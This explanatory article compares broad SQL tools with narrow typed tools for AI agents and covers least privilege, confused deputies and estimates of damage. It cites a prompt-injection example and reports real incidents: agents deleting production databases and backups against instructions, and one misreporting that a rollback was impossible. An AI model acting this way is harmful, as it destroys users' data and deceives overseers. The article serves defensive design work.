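# How broad should an AI agent's tools be? From arbitrary SQL to narrow typed tools

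## What a tool lets an agent do

A large language model takes in text and produces text, so it can describe how to refund an order but can't issue the refund itself. Developers let a model act by connecting it to tools, which are functions that software offers to the model and that the model calls by writing their names and arguments. An AI agent is a model that calls tools in a loop on a person's behalf. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarize the information about an event in recent emails and save the summary to a file. The agent searches the mailbox, retrieves the messages and writes the file, using a tool for each step.

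Developers decide how much a single tool can do. A broad tool may accept any statement in a database language such as SQL and leave the model to write the operation. A narrow one may perform a single business action and take an order number and a reason as inputs. The broad tool lets the agent handle requests that nobody foresaw, but it also lets a mistake or an attack do more harm.

An online shop with invented figures illustrates the choice. It has 100,000 customers and has taken 400,000 orders averaging $50, or $20 million in all. Its AI support agent handles 500 sessions a day. Customers log in before they chat, so the shop's software can identify them. One customer types "refund my late order".

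### One call, step by step

Suppose the shop gives its agent a tool called `issue_refund(order_id, reason)`. A developer first writes a tool schema, which declares the tool's name, its description and the types of its parameters:

```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Refund one order in full.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": { "type": "integer" },
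      "reason": { "type": "string",
                  "enum": ["late", "damaged", "missing"] }
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "reason"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The call then runs as follows.

1. The shop's application sends the model the customer's message, a list of that customer's recent orders, and the schema.
2. The model replies with a structured request in place of prose: the name `issue_refund`, with `order_id` 81442 and `reason` "late".
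3. The application checks the request against the schema. An order number made of letters fails, and so does the reason "bored".
4. The application's code connects to the database with a stored credential and records the refund.
5. The application sends the result back to the model as text, and the model either calls another tool or writes its answer to the customer.

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the same loop. Claude receives the tool's schema and the result, but never the code that produces the result. Anthropic runs a few tools, such as web search, on its own servers, but the developer's code executes most tool calls.

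The check in step 3 can happen while the model is producing the request or after the request is finished. OpenAI's *Function calling* recommends a strict mode, which makes the output fit the schema as it is produced. Without strict mode, the fit is best effort and not guaranteed. The application can also check the finished request and return an error that explains the problem, so that the model can correct the call and try again. Both checks cover only the request's form. The order numbers 81442 and 81443 both pass as integers, and only the code in step 4 can find out whether order 81443 belongs to someone else.

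Step 4 also determines what the agent can do to the database. The model only produces a request, and code with a credential acts on it. Evan Tahler of Arcade, a company that sells tool infrastructure for agents, recommends giving the database password to the tool's code without passing it through the model, which might display or leak it. Tahler (2025), in *Designing SQL Tools for AI Agents*, also separates instructions from limits. A prompt conveys what the developer wants, while the database or a narrow layer of code above it enforces what the agent may do. A tool's authority is everything it can read or change with the credential it runs with, and rewording the schema's description does not change that authority.

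### The SQL behind the tools

The shop keeps its records in tables: one row per customer in `customers`, one row per order in `orders`, and one row per refund in `refunds`. Programs read and change these tables in SQL, the standard language of relational databases. `SELECT` reads rows, `INSERT` adds them, `UPDATE` changes them and `DELETE` removes them. The last two act on the rows that meet a condition written after the word `WHERE`. Without a condition, `UPDATE` changes every row in the table and `DELETE` removes every row, and the database accepts both as valid statements. The manual for PostgreSQL, an open-source database, includes the warning "Caveat programmer" with its example `DELETE FROM products;`, which empties the table.

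Other statements change the structure of the database. `ALTER TABLE` can add or remove a column, and `DROP TABLE` discards a table and its rows. Database engineers call these schema changes, where "schema" means the layout of the tables, not a tool schema.

A connection's permissions depend on its role, the database account it runs under. A role can be limited to reading only two columns of one table. It can also be a superuser, which bypasses all permission checks except the right to log in, according to PostgreSQL's *Role Attributes*. An administrator can restrict a role further with a view, a saved query that other queries can read as if it were a table. The shop could define a view of `orders` that omits the delivery addresses and give its agent's role access only to that view.

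A transaction groups several statements so that either all of them take effect or none does. PostgreSQL's *Transactions* gives the example of a bank transfer, in which the debit to Alice and the credit to Bob must happen together. The program starts a transaction with `BEGIN` and ends it with `COMMIT`, or with `ROLLBACK` to cancel everything since `BEGIN`. If nobody issues `BEGIN`, the database commits each successful statement immediately, although some client libraries open a transaction automatically. Unless an agent's tool opens a transaction, a wrong `UPDATE` is therefore already permanent when the model reads the result.

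A prepared statement separates the operation from the values in it. PostgreSQL's *PREPARE* explains that the database parses a statement with numbered placeholders, such as `$1` and `$2`, and the program supplies the values later. Because the parsing comes first, a value cannot become a command. If a customer enters `DROP TABLE orders` as a surname, the database stores that text as the surname.

### The same refund through a broad tool

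Now suppose the shop gives its agent `execute_sql(statement)` instead, a tool whose schema has one parameter, a string. Developers do build such tools. Many developers publish their tools using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a format Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI applications with outside systems. A program called an MCP server answers the message `tools/list` with its schemas and runs a tool when it receives `tools/call`. The project's release post of July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026), reports close to half a billion monthly downloads of the main MCP software kits. The specification released that day, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), illustrates one feature with a tool named `execute_sql`, which takes a region and a query, both strings.

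The protocol specifies the message format but lets the server's developer decide how broad each tool is. It requires servers to validate all inputs and implement access controls, and it recommends that a human be able to refuse any call. But if a parameter's type is "string", any SQL statement satisfies the schema, so the server needs additional rules to reject some statements.

To serve the customer, the model first looks for the late order:

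```sql
SELECT id, total, promised_on, delivered_on
FROM orders WHERE customer_id = 20617;
```

It reads the result, picks order 81442 and writes a second statement. In this shop a payment program pays out every new row in `refunds`, so adding a row is enough:

```sql
INSERT INTO refunds (order_id, amount, reason)
SELECT id, total, 'late' FROM orders
WHERE id = 81442;
```

The customer gets the money, just as with `issue_refund`. The code inside `issue_refund` may even run nearly the same SQL, as a prepared statement:

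```sql
INSERT INTO refunds (order_id, amount, reason)
SELECT id, total, $2 FROM orders
WHERE id = $1 AND customer_id = $3;
```

A developer wrote the prepared statement's operation, tables and condition months before the customer complained. The model supplies `$1` and `$2`, and the application fills in `$3` from the login, which makes it a bound parameter, a value the model cannot set. A real version would also refuse to refund the same order twice. With `execute_sql`, the model writes the whole statement anew in each session. If it leaves out the last line of the `INSERT`, the statement refunds all 400,000 orders. The statement is still a string of valid SQL, and the database will run it if the tool's role has permission to add refunds.

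But the broad tool can handle requests that the narrow one can't. Another customer asks which of her orders since spring came late and what she paid for them in total. The agent can answer her with one `SELECT`, but not with `issue_refund`. A third customer wants half his money back because one of two parcels was late. `issue_refund` has no parameter for an amount, so the agent has to refund the whole order or pass him to staff. With `execute_sql`, the model could write the smaller amount into the statement, whether or not the shop's policy allows partial refunds.

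### How an agent comes to make the wrong call

The model sometimes misreads a date or misunderstands what a column means. The same prompt can also produce different outputs on different runs, as Christodorescu and colleagues point out, so a hundred correct refunds in testing do not guarantee that the next one will be correct.

An outsider can also cause the wrong call on purpose. In a prompt injection, the agent reads data containing text that it follows as an instruction. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI travel agent that queries a flight-search tool compromised by an attacker. A note field in the tool's response contains an instruction to authorize a $500 payment to the attacker's account, and a poorly protected agent may carry it out. The shop's agent could encounter such text in places such as the delivery instructions that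 customers type at checkout, which it reads when it looks up an order.

Training a model to ignore injected text helps, but Christodorescu and colleagues give two reasons why it is not enough. First, training does not guarantee that the model will ignore the text. If a check correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests, an attacker with a shop login can keep trying to find one of the 1% it allows. Second, agents have to follow some of the instructions they come across, such as the documentation of a tool they are about to use. To tell harmful instructions from useful ones, an agent has to consider where the text came from and how much it changes the task, but current agents have little reliable information about where text came from.

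Long before language models, security engineers faced a similar problem with programs they could not fully trust. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's 1975 paper "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" includes least privilege among its eight design principles. Under this rule, a component should hold only the permissions its task needs. If the component fails or someone else takes control of it, it can do only what those permissions allow. Zhang and colleagues add that a component should give up any extra permission as soon as the action that required it ends.

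The rule is harder to apply to an agent than to an ordinary program. The developer of a phone app knows what the app is for and can list its permissions before anyone installs it, but an agent gets its task from a user's instruction. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent told to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent needs access to that one page and permission to write in its comment box. If the user next asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs permission to write. The shop's agent handles 500 sessions a day, and their requirements can't be known in advance. A fixed set of permissions that covered all of them would give almost every session more access than it needs.

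Least privilege concerns how much a component may do. Norm Hardy's "The Confused Deputy" (1988) describes a related problem, which concerns whom the component acts for. A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority at the request of someone who lacks that authority. Hardy's example was a compiler on a commercial time-sharing system. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there, and users could name a file to receive its debugging output. One user named the system's billing file, which was in the same directory. He didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

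A support agent is in the compiler's position because its tools run with the shop's credential while its requests come from strangers. If a customer asks for a refund on order 81443, which belongs to someone else, the shop's database role has permission to record it. The guidance in the Model Context Protocol's tools specification applies here: an identifier that passes through a model confers no permission, so the server should check the caller's authorization on each call. In `issue_refund`, the condition `customer_id = $3` performs that check. With `execute_sql`, the check exists only if the model writes it or someone has built it into the database.

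The shop's developers therefore have to decide which tools to supply and what permissions and checks those tools need, as well as what form their parameters take. If they run `execute_sql` under a read-only role, the missing `WHERE` can't cause any refunds, but the agent can't issue legitimate ones either. If they leave the ownership check out of `issue_refund`, the narrow tool will refund any order to anyone who can guess its number. If they supply both tools, the agent will choose between them in each session.

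## Placing a tool on the spectrum

`execute_sql` and `issue_refund` are near opposite ends of a range of designs. From broadest to narrowest, the common designs are these, each with a signature (a name and parameters) that the shop might use:

| Design | Signature | What one call can do |
|---|---|---|
| Shell | `run_shell(command)` | Run any program on a machine |
| SQL, administrator role | `execute_sql(statement)` | Read, change or discard any table |
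| SQL, limited role | `execute_sql(statement)` | Whatever the role permits, such as reading orders and adding refunds |
| Read-only SQL | `execute_sql(statement)` | Read any table but change none |
| SQL over curated views | `execute_sql(statement)` | Read only the views that developers have prepared |
| Metric query | `query_metric(metric, group_by, period)` | Compute a figure with an agreed definition, such as refunds by month |
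| Parameterised template | `late_orders(customer_id, since)` | Run one prewritten query with new values |
| One-action typed tool | `set_order_status(order_id, status)` | Change the status of one order |
| Typed tool with bound identity | `issue_refund(order_id, reason)` | Refund one order of the logged-in customer |

Four of these designs give the model the same signature, a tool that accepts a string of SQL. Only the database role determines whether `DROP TABLE orders` deletes the shop's order records or produces an error. The schema of `issue_refund` also doesn't show its main safeguard, the bound customer ID. To place a tool on the spectrum, a developer therefore has to read its code and its database role's permissions as well as its schema.

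This order holds for typical versions of each design, but particular tools can be exceptions. A template that contains an `UPDATE` without a `WHERE` clause can do more harm than arbitrary SQL run under a role that can change only one small table.

*Automating Android Build Repair* (2025) compares three points on such a range for a single job. Some agents had a shell, some had `run_gradle`, which runs the program that builds Android apps, and some had the more specific `run_build`. The specific tools all wrap shell commands, and agents repaired more builds as their tools became more specific. This result measures success at the job rather than how much damage each tool could do, which can't be determined from the tool's signature alone.

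### Exploratory and operational tools

In July 2025, Tahler, whose employer Arcade sells tool infrastructure, divided SQL tools into exploratory and operational ones. Exploratory tools answer questions that nobody has listed in advance, mostly for staff who search a data warehouse (a large database that gathers records from a company's other software). His main condition is that these tools be read-only. Operational tools do known jobs and may change data. They run prepared statements, and their developers validate every parameter and list the allowed values when there are only a few.

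Tahler also treats the groups as stages. A team starts with something like `execute_query()`, learns which questions recur, and builds tools such as `GetRecentSalesWinsBySalesperson()` for them. He expects the later tools to be more accurate and to work with tighter permissions, but he also expects the team to need many more of them. He gives no measurements.

Other vendors' guides make a similar distinction. In *Designing tools for autonomous AI Agents*, Alas (2024), an Amazon employee, contrasts a general `InvokeSQLQuery` tool with specialised tools that are faster and more accurate but cover less and take more work to build. Alas calls this a tradeoff between capability and efficiency. Elastic's *Building effective database retrieval tools for context engineering* recommends supplying a general search tool for requests that engineers could not anticipate and specialised tools for requests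 that recur.

These divisions help a team decide what to build first, but tools within each group can still differ greatly. One of Tahler's operational examples is `update_user_payment_plan(user_id, payment_plan)`, which he labels safe in a code comment. The plan has to come from a fixed list, but the model supplies the user's ID. Unless the code checks that ID against the login, a confused or manipulated agent can change anybody's plan. A version that took the ID from the login would also be operational, but it could change only the logged-in customer's plan.

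Tahler also associates general tools with elevated permissions in his description of the stages. But his advice on exploratory tools suggests that a general tool can have narrow permissions. For example, a tool can accept any `SELECT` and still run under a role that can read only two columns of one table.

### Four questions about breadth

No standard scale of breadth exists for deciding such cases. NIST, the US standards institute, held a workshop with about 140 experts to start a taxonomy of agent tools, and noted that nobody had yet attempted a comprehensive one.

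A single label from narrow to general is also hard to apply consistently. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, sorted 177,436 publicly available MCP tools by two properties. The first was whether a tool reads data, reasons about it or acts on something. The second, generality, was whether it gives access to a constrained environment, such as one company's service, or an unconstrained one, such as a web browser. A language model assigned the labels, and human experts checked samples. They agreed with 81% of the labels for the first property but only 72% for generality. Agreement among raters was 0.7 for the first property and 0.3 for generality, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

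The label matters because general-purpose servers supplied 14.3% of the tools in Stein's data but 45.4% of the downloads. Downloads count installations rather than calls, so they are a rough guide to use. Stein's definition depends on the environment a tool gives access to, not the form of its parameters, so an `execute_sql` tool connected to one shop's database might well count as narrow even though it accepts any statement.

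It is easier to ask four smaller questions about a tool, and the answers needn't agree.

**Which operations can a call perform?** In a database, the operations are reading, adding, changing and deleting rows, and changing the structure of tables. A read-only role allows only reading. `issue_refund` can only add a row, but in this shop a new row in `refunds` sends money to somebody, so the developer should describe the operation by its effect on the business as well as by its SQL keyword.

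**Which objects can a tool act on?** The objects may be tables, columns and rows, or files and outside services. If the tool queries a view without delivery addresses, it can't reach that column. Binding the customer's ID limits the tool to that customer's rows. The shop's customers have placed four orders each on average, so a typical session can reach four orders instead of 400,000.

**Which values can the model supply?** A status from a list of five gives the model few options, and an order number gives it more. With free text, it also matters whether the software stores or searches the text, or runs it as a command. Elastic gives the example of finding the five resolved support tickets most similar to a new problem. In one version, the model passes a complete database query to `search_support_tickets`. In the other, it calls `find_similar_customer_resolved_tickets(problem_description)`,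 and the developer has already written the query. Both parameters are strings, but while a strange problem description can produce useless results, it can't turn the search into a different operation.

**Can one call combine operations?** Agents usually combine operations when they call a shell. *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with a command shell on tasks in a simulated software company. The median call contained four commands, and about 94% of calls combined or structured commands in some way, such as by sending one command's output to the next. On separate tasks in banking, consulting and law, the median was 1.5 commands, but the calls often contained longer embedded programs, and 68% had loops or other control flow.

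An agent can combine operations without a shell. Mak and colleagues also tested programmatic tool calling, in which the model writes a program that can only call typed tools from a fixed catalogue. The catalogue still limits the verbs and objects, but the program can repeat them. If the shop put `set_order_status` in such a catalogue, a three-line loop could change every order, even though each call changes only one.

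Combination also makes a request harder to check before it runs. *The Rule of Least Power* (Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn, 2006), written for the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, discusses this problem for computer languages in general. It advises people who publish on the web to choose the least powerful language suitable for the purpose. Its scale runs from plain data to Turing-complete languages such as Java and C, which can express any computation a computer can perform. SQL appears at two points on the scale because some versions are nearly Turing-complete and more powerful versions are fully so. In general, nobody can determine what a program in a Turing-complete language will do without running it.

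Tools differ in the same way. Software can determine from the arguments alone that `set_order_status(81442, "shipped")` concerns one order. To find out how many orders an `UPDATE` would change, it has to count the matching rows in the database. To find out how many a shell script with loops would change, it may have to run the script.

Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn were mainly concerned with the reuse of published information, so applying their rule to agents is an extension. They add that less powerful languages are usually easier to secure, but warn that when a language is too weak, people work around its limits and produce something complicated and unclear. Similarly, an agent that has no way to refund half an order may refund all of it.

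### Counting calls and counting rows

Counting the different calls a tool allows gives a rough measure of its breadth. `set_order_status` takes one of 400,000 orders and one of five statuses, so it allows 400,000 × 5 = 2 million possible calls, each of which changes one row. If the model can instead write an `UPDATE` with any condition, the statement can select any of 2^400,000 subsets of the orders, because each order either meets the condition or doesn't. That number has more than 120,000 digits, even before counting the choice of a new status.

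The count measures expressive power, but it is a poor guide to harm. Two more tools illustrate this: `set_order_status` with an added note of exactly 200 characters from an alphabet of 100, and `cancel_all_orders()`, which has no parameters.

| Tool | Possible calls | Most orders one call can change |
|---|---|---|
| `set_order_status(order_id, status)` | 2 million | 1 |
| The same tool with a 200-character note | 2 million × 10^400 | 1 |
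| `UPDATE` with a free condition | At least 2^400,000 | 400,000 |
| `cancel_all_orders()` | 1 | 400,000 |

The note greatly increases the number of possible calls, but each call still affects only one order. `cancel_all_orders()` allows only one call, but that call would cancel every order and seriously disrupt the shop's business. With the free `UPDATE`, the likely accident is a missing or overly loose condition that selects all the orders or a large share of them. The danger doesn't come from the obscure subsets that account for nearly all of its possible calls.

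A more useful measure is the largest number of rows that a single permitted call could read, and the largest number it could change. The two numbers need separate entries because reading and changing data can cause different harms. Read-only SQL on the shop's database can't change any rows, but it can read all 100,000 customer records in one call.

The measure has limits. An agent can call `set_order_status` 400,000 times, so a small reach per call doesn't limit how many rows it can change in a session. But separate calls give the shop's software repeated chances to notice a problem and stop the agent, which a single `UPDATE` doesn't. Mistakes in some rows also do more harm than mistakes in others. A wrong status may confuse a customer, while a wrong row in `refunds` costs $50 on average.

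### Two misleading signatures

Tahler also publishes a tool called `execute_select_query`, with which the model still writes the SQL query, but in pieces. The tool looks more like a typed tool than `execute_sql` does because it has ten named parameters instead of one. Eight of them, including `select_clause`, `from_clause`, `where_clause` and `join_clause`, are free text, and the tool joins them into one query. The other two are integers that set how many rows to return and how many to skip.

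The separate parameters may help the model remember the parts of a query, and the tool's description tells it to look up the tables first. They remove very little from what it can ask. Even the default limit of 100 rows is weaker than it looks, since the model can raise it, and a limit in SQL applies only to the rows that come back. If the shop's `customers` table has a column of email addresses, this query returns a single row:

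```sql
SELECT string_agg(email, ',')
FROM customers LIMIT 100;
```

That row contains all 100,000 addresses, joined by commas. PostgreSQL also accepts a `DELETE` inside a `WITH` clause, and `with_clause` is one of the tool's parameters, so the word "select" in the tool's name doesn't guarantee that it only reads. Tahler's separate advice to give the role only `SELECT` permission does prevent the deletion, and it would work equally well for a tool with one parameter called `statement`.

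Conversely, full SQL on a disposable copy looks broader than it is. Suppose the shop copies its database to an isolated machine, gives an analysis agent an administrator role there, and discards the copy when the session ends. The signature is `execute_sql(statement)` and the role is the most powerful one available, but if the agent drops the `orders` table, the shop loses only the time needed to make another copy. Counting all reachable rows gives 400,000 orders, the same as for the live database. If the count covers only records that somebody relies on, the number the agent can change is zero.

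The figure for reading does not fall in the same way, because the copy contains real names and addresses unless the shop removes them first. The agent can reveal them in its answers, or send them elsewhere if the machine has a network connection. The isolation also has to cover the whole machine, because a PostgreSQL superuser can start other programs on the database's host. A copy is useful only for some jobs. Block, a payments company, lets an agent query a copy of a user's calendar with SQL, but an agent can't refund a customer by adding a row to the `refunds` table in a copy that will be discarded.

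Mak and colleagues make a similar exception, recommending the shell alone where an organisation can isolate arbitrary execution. It outscored typed tools on both of their sets of tasks. Where security or compliance rules require a fixed catalogue, they recommend programs restricted to typed tools. They tested in simulated workplaces, where a wrong command could not reach a real customer, so their scores are much better evidence for using a shell in isolated settings than on the shop's live systems.

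### Permission and authority

Both signatures are misleading because a tool's expressive power, the range of operations the model can ask for, can vary independently of its authority. `execute_select_query` has great expressive power, but its authority depends on the database role it runs under. SQL on a disposable copy of the database has even greater expressive power but no authority to change the shop's records.

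Mark Miller's doctoral thesis, *Robust Composition* (2006), distinguishes a program's permissions from its authority. Permissions cover what the program may do to the objects it can access directly, while authority covers all the effects it can cause, including those it causes through other programs. In Miller's example, Bob has no permission to write to a computer's password file, but Alice does, and she writes whatever text Bob asks her to. Bob therefore has the authority to write to the file, although a list of his permissions would not show it.

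The shop's model is in Bob's position, and the tools' code is in Alice's. `execute_sql` runs any statement, so the model can do everything the role can. `issue_refund` may run under a role that can refund every order, but it issues one refund at a time, and only after checking whose order it is. If its code is correct, the model gains only a small part of the role's power.

A tool can also have more authority than its database permissions suggest. A role that can only add rows to `refunds` can still move money through the payment program, so a developer who rates the tool by those permissions alone would miss the payments.

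Miller shows that a tool's exact authority cannot be determined in general, because it depends on how every program involved will behave. He describes two estimates that may overstate it but should not understate it. The easier one follows every chain of permissions and assumes that each program along it might do anything its permissions allow. For `issue_refund`, this gives authority over all 400,000 orders. The tighter estimate takes into account the behaviour of code that the developer has reason to rely on, and for the same tool it gives one order per call, belonging to the logged-in customer. A developer who used the easier estimate everywhere would reject many acceptable tools, but it is the right one for code that nobody has reviewed. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016), which Miller co-wrote, later proposed formal definitions of these estimates.

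`run_build`, the narrowest tool in the Android project, shows why the code behind a tool matters. Android build scripts are programs, so an agent that can edit them can make `run_build` execute the agent's own code. Without isolation, `run_build` may then let the agent do nearly as much as a shell would, even though its signature suggests that it does one thing.

How a request identifies its object also affects how much authority a tool needs. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* compares two Unix commands that make the same copy of a file but need very different authority. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the program `cp` receives two file names as text and opens the files itself, so it must run with permission to open any file the user might name. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the user's shell opens the two files and hands them to `cat`, which needs access to nothing else.

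An order number from the model is like a file name given to `cp`, because the code that receives it needs access to every order the number could refer to. If the application opens a connection that reaches only the logged-in customer's orders, the code is more like `cat`. `issue_refund` falls between the two because its role can reach every order, but one line of its SQL limits it to the customer's own.

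Neither safeguard prevents an honest customer from getting a refund, because she never needed access to other people's orders. Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro argue in *The Structure of Authority* (2004) that programmers commonly grant excess authority to gain functionality, although they could have both functionality and security. The shop can have both with the ownership check. A customer who wants half his money back is a harder case, because the tool needs a new parameter for the amount, and a mistaken or manipulated model can set that parameter too.

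## Estimating the damage a tool can do

If the shop adds an amount parameter to its refund tool, it can estimate beforehand how much a wrong amount could cost. A tool's blast radius is the most harm it can do before someone or something stops it. Developers can estimate it for one call, for one session or for everything a credential gives access to. They need to say which, because one figure can be thousands of times larger than another.

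The blast radius is a worst case, so it doesn't show how often anything will go wrong. This makes it easier to estimate, because nobody has to guess how often a model will make a mistake such as misreading a date. It is also the right figure for assessing attacks, because an attacker who controls an agent can choose the most harmful call available.

### A procedure in five steps

1. List what the credential can read, change and delete. Start from the permissions of the database role or access token, and follow the effects into other programs, such as the one that pays out the shop's refunds. If the agent has a shell, include every credential it could find on the machine.
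2. Find the most that one call can touch. Count only limits that code or the database enforces, not those in the prompt.
3. Multiply by the number of calls the agent can make before something stops it. A fixed cap on calls gives this number directly. Without a cap, multiply the rate of calls by the time it takes someone to notice.
4. Mark what the shop can undo, and from where. For each backup, note how old it may be, who can restore it, and whether the agent's own credential can delete it.
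5. Count disclosure separately from damage to data. Restoring a table does nothing about the copy that a stranger has already read.

For harm measured in money, the first three steps give an upper limit:

```
damage = min(T, m × n)
```

T is the value of everything the credential can affect, m is the most value one call can affect, and n is the number of calls the agent makes before it is stopped.

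### The shop's refunds

Suppose the agent has `execute_sql` under a role that can add refunds. T is 400,000 orders × $50, or $20 million. The `INSERT` with the missing condition adds a refund for every order, so m is also $20 million. If the shop recorded refunds in a column of `orders` instead, a single `UPDATE` without a condition would cost the same. Faster detection wouldn't help in either case, because one call does all the damage.

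Even the $20 million figure holds only if the payment program never pays back more than the customer paid. If it instead pays whatever amount the model writes in the row, the only limit is the money in the shop's account.

Suppose the agent has only a refund tool, whose code rejects refunds above $100 and allows at most 20 calls per session. The model can still supply any order number, but the tool can refund at most $2,000 per session (20 × $100). If the application also binds the tool to the logged-in customer, the tool can refund only that customer's orders. The average customer has four orders, worth about $200 in total.

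| Tool | Most one call can pay out | Calls that matter in a session | Exposure per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| `execute_sql` with permission to add refunds | $20 million | 1 | $20 million |
| Refund tool with both caps, any order | $100 | 20 | $2,000 |
| The same tool, logged-in customer's orders only | $100 | 4 on average | About $200 |

The $200 is an average. A customer with 30 large orders could get 20 refunds of $100, so the cap still matters for the shop's best customers.

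Per-session figures also leave out repeated attacks. Someone who has learned to manipulate the agent can take another $2,000 in each new session with the unbound tool. With the bound tool, the attacker gets nothing more once the shop has refunded his own orders, provided the code blocks a second refund on the same order.

The damage from a fault that affects every session has to be calculated differently. An update to the model might, for instance, make the agent grant a refund to anyone who complains. Over a day's 500 sessions, the unbound tool could pay out up to $1 million and the bound one about $100,000. If staff check the total every hour and switch the tool off when the total looks wrong, about 21 sessions run before they act, which reduces the exposure to about $42,000 for the unbound tool and $4,200 for the bound one.

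The fourth step, undoing the damage, gives different answers for different kinds of harm:

| Harm | Can the shop undo it? | How |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong order status | Yes, if it kept the old value | From a change history or a backup |
| Dropped `orders` table | Mostly | From a backup, without the orders placed since |
| Refund paid in error | Perhaps in part | By recovering the money from customers |
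| Customer's address disclosed | No | |

Deleting a row from `refunds` doesn't bring the money back, so a database backup is no protection against wrong refunds.

The shop can measure disclosure by counting the customers whose data a tool could expose. `execute_sql` could expose all 100,000, even under a read-only role. The refund tool exposes nobody if it returns only a confirmation. If it also returned the delivery address, the unbound version could disclose the addresses of up to 20 other customers in a session.

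Reading can also interrupt the service. Google's Android developer guide *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* warns that a manipulated model could make a service unresponsive by running complex database queries or calling the service in a loop. A read-only role doesn't prevent this either, so the shop would also need to limit how long each query can run and how often the agent can send one.

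### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms and other rental businesses use for reservations, payments and customer records. In April 2026 an AI agent deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers relied on. Much of the public account comes from a post on X by the founder, Jer Crane, which the sites etc md and Readwise copied. Railway, the company that hosted the database, confirmed the central facts in a blog post by Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

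The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane's post, it was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where PocketOS tests changes, when it found a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage on which Railway keeps a database. This required an API token, a string that identifies a program to Railway and gives it access. The agent found one in a file unrelated to the task.

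PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom web domains. Crane writes that Railway didn't warn that the token could also delete live data. Abdelwahab confirms that the token had account scope, the broadest available, which covers everything in every workspace the user belongs to. Railway also offered tokens limited to a single workspace or project. Abdelwahab concedes that the choice wasn't obvious and that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required.

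The agent then sent a single request containing the command `volumeDelete` and the volume's identifier. Railway's software accepted the token and deleted the volume immediately. If someone had deleted the volume from Railway's web dashboard, the company would have waited 48 hours, during which the user could have cancelled. Crane said it took nine seconds, according to Global Community Weekly's *AI Agent Deletes Startup's Database In 9 Seconds, Founder Says*.

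The agent's reasons are less certain than its actions. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* quotes the agent telling Crane that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and adds that its rules told it never to run destructive commands unasked. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advises caution about what the chatbot reported about itself. The accounts also seem to differ about where the agent was working. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* states that PocketOS used it on live infrastructure, not strictly in a test environment. Both can be true, because the task was in staging but the token reached the live systems.

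PocketOS had backups, but Railway stored them on the same volume, and its documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. The newest copy Crane could recover himself was three months old. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface, and that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer. According to SecureWorld, Railway's chief executive responded that weekend and his team restored the data from those backups in about an hour. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage, so PocketOS probably spent most of that time waiting for the restoration to begin.

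Accounts differ on whether PocketOS lost any data permanently. The OECD's incident database entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), refers to significant data loss, but its text is an AI-generated summary. Abdelwahab states that the customer has all its data back.

PocketOS couldn't have counted on this recovery. Earlier in April, another customer had deleted the wrong volume, which held its production data, and asked for help in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026). A Railway employee replied that `volumeDelete` was immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated. Anyone who relied on the documentation for step 4 would have marked the database as unrecoverable.

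Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to deletions through its API. It also delays the deletion of backups and, according to a reply in the forum thread *What are best practices for backing up the production data?*, is separating backups from volumes. Abdelwahab promises to re-examine how customers choose a token's scope.

The token's scope gave the agent access to the live database, and the location of the backups turned one deletion into a crisis. A smaller scope alone might not have been enough, because Railway's workspace and project tokens limit where a token works but not which operations it allows. A project token for managing the live service's domains could presumably still have deleted that service's volume. PocketOS needed a token that could only manage domains.

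A narrower tool would have helped only if it had replaced the agent's other ways of reaching Railway. VPNCentral's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds* reports that Railway's official MCP server already left out destructive actions. The agent didn't need that server, because it could read files on the developer's machine and send requests directly. Abdelwahab claims that the predefined tools on Railway's remote MCP server make it impossible for an agent to go rogue, but they can't restrain an agent that also has a shell and a token. The remote server also uses short-lived tokens and leaves none on disk for an agent to find, which would have mattered more here than its predefined tools.

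### Other deletions

Replit's AI agent builds and operates software for users. In July 2025 it deleted the production database of a user, Jason Lemkin, although he had told it to change nothing during a code freeze. According to Vanlightly's account of Lemkin's social media post, the agent also told him that a rollback was impossible. The loss was temporary only because Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered his data. The damage was large because the agent could still delete production data and the freeze was only an instruction. A read-only database role would have enforced the freeze.

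Madden (2026) mentions two other failures in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*. One agent responded to a schema warning by dropping 87 tables. Another deleted a database on RDS, Amazon's database hosting service, along with its snapshots. The first failure did so much damage because the agent could drop tables, and a tool that could change rows but not the structure of the database would have prevented it. The second resembles PocketOS, since one credential could delete both the data and the copies. If the tool had lacked permission to delete snapshots, they would have remained available to restore the database.

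Madden, writing for the database software company Prisma, calls such events tool failures and not really agent failures. Prisma has a commercial interest in that view, and a more careful model might not have made the same calls. But a developer can remove a permission without waiting for such a model.

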